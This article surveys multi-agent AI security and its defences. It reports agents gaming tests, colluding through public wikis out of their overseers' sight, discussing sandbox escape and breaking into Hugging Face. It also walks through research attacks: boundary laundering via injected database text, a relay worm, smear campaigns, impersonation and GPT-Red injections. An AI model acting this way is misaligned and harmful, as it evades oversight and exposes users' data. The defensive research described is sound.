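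Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may be different. Ars Technica says the agents were probably being tested on hacking ability, while Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says they were being tested on web research.

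OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had written to "several internet sites". In its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the agents had used more than ten other websites in this way. A week later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the reporting rules it had promised in its statement, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

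The wiki gave the agents a shared memory outside OpenAI's control. One agent's discovery could help thousands of others, including agents that started after the first had shut down. It is unclear how much this improved their test results. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who reviewed some of the messages for Reuters, said the greatest threat from advanced AI may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than a single superintelligent system. The wiki is evidence that agents will collude without being told to, although they colluded mostly to pass tests.

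Similar coordination has led to an attack on outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that another group of its agents had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that those agents used an OpenAI file-sharing service as their message board, first to work out how to cheat on a cybersecurity test and then to plan the break-in.

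## Why do defences for single systems fall short, and what helps?

Most protections for AI are single-system defences, in which developers train, test or safeguard one model or agent at a time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that these defences can't be enough because security is non-compositional, which means that agents that are each secure alone can form an insecure system.

Suppose a hospital has a records agent that may read patient files but can't send anything outside the hospital, and a transport agent that can email taxi firms but may not open patient files. The transport agent asks the records agent why a patient needs a special car and gets back a short summary that includes the diagnosis. It pastes the summary into its booking, so the taxi firm now has the diagnosis even though neither agent broke its rules.

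The example shows that securing each agent does not guarantee a secure system. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection this approach gives in practice.

### Testing the claim on protected agents

A fair test needs agents that are secure on their own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used CaMeL, a 2025 design that protects an agent from prompt injection by splitting it into two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but it can't use tools or change the plan. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and can check those labels against a policy before each tool call.

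The researchers protected three agents in this way: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the instruction as untrusted data, so their plans did not change. But the orchestrator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

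Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted command for the next. They also show that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this gap if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They ran CaMeL without data policies, though, and a policy against emailing strangers might have stopped this particular theft.

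Giving each agent its own CaMeL still cut the attack success rate on the researchers' benchmark from 12.9% to 0.2%. A determined attacker who knew about the gap would target it, so their success rate may be higher than 0.2%.

### Attacks on a network of 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents ran all the time, each acting for a human. A timer woke every agent every few minutes, and the agents posted on a forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The platform already enforced a 30-minute wait between posts and restricted the tools of agents with poor reputations.

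One attack was a worm disguised as a relay game. A single message told an agent to look up its owner's wallet data, send it back and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up the data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their usage limits.

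In a smear campaign, an attacker who never posted anything got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

Agents that tried to verify a claim could be fooled too. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told victims about the same invented audit and named the other two as references. One victim listed five of its conversation partners and summarised their private messages, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents resisted, and one replied that several agents making the same claim did not prove they had any authority.

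The attacker could also work through an innocent agent. The attacker messaged this agent, saying it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the other's setup. The innocent agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the target revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The innocent agent passed all of this to the attacker. Because the target had no contact with the attacker, no one could tell from its records who was behind the questions.

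Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce these attacks. That is true of the smear campaign, which needs many agents, but less convincing for the worm. A test on a single agent would have shown that it hands over wallet data on request, though not that the message would spread. Because these agents were not secure on their own, Microsoft's test is weaker evidence of non-compositional security than Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, but better evidence of what happens in a network of ordinary agents.

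A few agents also became more cautious without specific instructions. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research does not report how much this reduced the attacks' success.

### Influence between agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed similar influence on a smaller scale. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had email, a chat server and their own virtual computers. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution", kept in a web document that the researcher could still edit, and later added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in certain ways. On one of these days, the agent tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the constitution with another agent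 unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

Agreement between agents was not always reliable evidence. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim and treated their agreement as confirmation that it was false. But they had checked it by messaging the account reported stolen, and a thief using that account would have given the same answer.

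Other attacks failed. One agent decoded a disguised worm-like message and refused to broadcast it. Another refused a suspicious request to move a file, then warned an agent that had agreed to the same request. The warned agent said it would stop complying. These are single cases without success rates, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Failures without an attacker

Teams can fail even when nobody attacks them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

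The teams' programs usually missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another team.

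In the sepsis task, the main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the work, so teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Differences in testing the program, finding the harm and fixing it accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Attackers could also benefit when agents did not take responsibility, as in the hijacked Crew AI systems, where coding agents did not pass their warnings on to the orchestrator.

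### How far stronger models help

Hardening a model protects every agent that runs on it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, against a range of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

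OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which "fails on only 0.05%" of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says the model kept its general abilities and did not become safer merely by refusing more often.

A defence with a failure rate of 0.05% lets through an average of one attack in 2,000. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995^1,000).

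The same rate would stop most outbreaks, though. An infectious jailbreak dies out when β ≤ 2γ, so with β at 0.0005, it dies out if at least one carrier in 4,000 recovers each round. Even with no recovery, the number of carriers would take about 2,800 rounds to double.

Other attacks may succeed more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, because it trained on GPT-Red's attacks and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. For a type of injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", OpenAI says only that the success rate is below 10%, down from as high as 95% or more on GPT-5.1. On several benchmarks of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, which more closely resemble the attacks on multi-agent systems, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy. At a 3% failure rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts.

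The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model may fail together. OpenAI's average failure rate of 0.05% could mean that every text works at random on one try in 2,000, or that one text in 2,000 works every time. In both cases, an attacker who tries 1,000 different texts has a 39% chance of at least one success. A text that works at random compromises one agent and then barely spreads, whereas a text that always works compromises every copy of the model it reaches, so β is close to 1.

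Using different models for different agents would confine such an attack to part of the system, although attackers might then get in through the weakest model. Resistance to injections doesn't help in the hospital example, because nobody injects anything.

### Vaccines

A memory vaccine is a false memory of safely handling a malicious message, which developers add to an agent's history. In a passive vaccine the agent only refuses, while in an active one it also warns other agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested both types in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and compared them with written safety instructions.

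The researchers sent one agent a message meant to cause an explosion, then checked whether the agents carried out its instructions. They used five OpenAI models and 180 runs per defence. In a separate experiment, they measured cooperation by how often agents followed unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
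| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines cut the number of explosions from 42 to 18 without reducing cooperation. Written instructions worked about as well against the attack, but made agents refuse many harmless requests. According to the paper's abstract, the defences tended to reduce collaboration, but in the results only the instructions did so.

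Results varied widely around the averages. On GPT-4o-mini, half the runs ended in an explosion with or without a passive vaccine, but only 14% did with an active vaccine. The attacks were simple, all the models date from 2024, and whether agents follow odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork.

Researchers have also tried to protect image-reading agents from infectious jailbreaks, beginning with *Cowpox* (2025). *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes existing defences as releasing a cure more contagious than the attack, and criticises them for making the agents' responses more alike. That could be a serious problem if similar agents fail together.

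### Keeping instructions and data apart

Vaccines rely on the model to recognise an attack, whereas CaMeL limits what an attack can do even when the model is fooled. To protect communication between agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, while its program handles the data. No attack on their benchmark succeeded. The protection made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five they tested.

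This design suits systems where one agent gives another its orders. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* that it is a poor fit when agents from different organisations negotiate. A travel assistant, for example, can't fix its whole plan in advance, because its next step depends on what the hotel's agent offers.

### Firewalls between agents

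Abdelnabi and colleagues instead put two firewalls around the assistant. One turns each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night. A model fills in the form, and an ordinary program removes anything that does not fit. The firewall also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so a malicious instruction disguised as a hotel's name never reaches the assistant.

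The other firewall makes personal data less precise before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". This firewall never reads messages from outside, so an attacker can't persuade it.

The researchers tested the firewalls with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the firewalls cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 84% to 10%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions from 60% to 3%. In the travel tests, most models planned at least as well with the firewalls as without them, though Gemini 2.5 Pro met slightly fewer of the user's goals.

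The main drawback is that each subject needs its own form. A model drew up the forms from earlier harmless conversations, and in these tests they had between 112 and 217 fields. An agent that has to read arbitrary web pages could not work this way. The form stops persuasion but not lies, since a false price is still a valid number.

### Permissions, isolation and identity

Other measures limit the damage once an attack gets through. Under least privilege, each agent has only the access its task requires. The hospital's records agent, for example, could tell the transport agent that a patient needs a wheelchair-accessible car but not why. However, someone has to decide in advance what each agent needs, and agents become less able to handle unexpected tasks.

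Isolation keeps a compromised agent from changing anything that matters. The OpenClaw sandbox that stopped AgentWorm works this way, but it also discards changes the owner wants in the instruction file.

Agents also need a reliable way to tell who is giving them orders. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an attacker changed their display name to match the owner's. In the existing channel, the agent noticed the different account and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and instruction files on the attacker's orders. Checking the account's permanent identifier in every channel would have prevented this, but not the "onboarding buddy" attack, because the innocent agent was not impersonating anyone.

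Microsoft Research therefore recommends recording which messages agents send to each other, limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, and quarantining suspected outbreaks, though it did not test these measures. A limit on forwarding would have stopped the relay worm sooner, but it would also interrupt legitimate tasks that pass through many agents. Detailed records would make attacks easier to trace, but they would contain private information that attackers could steal.

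### When several agents are safer than one

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that an attack on one part of a multi-agent system can spread and cause the whole system to fail catastrophically. Such cascades are hard to stop because the failed part can be difficult to find. But extra agents can also protect a system, because one agent can take over when another fails or catch another's mistake, as happened with the file request in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory.

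The benefit of using several agents to check for attacks depends on how independent they are. Suppose three agents each check a message and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they are copies that miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Different models can also miss the same attacks if they rely on the same evidence, such as an account that an attacker may control. An extra agent is most useful when it checks against a separate source and has the authority to stop the work.
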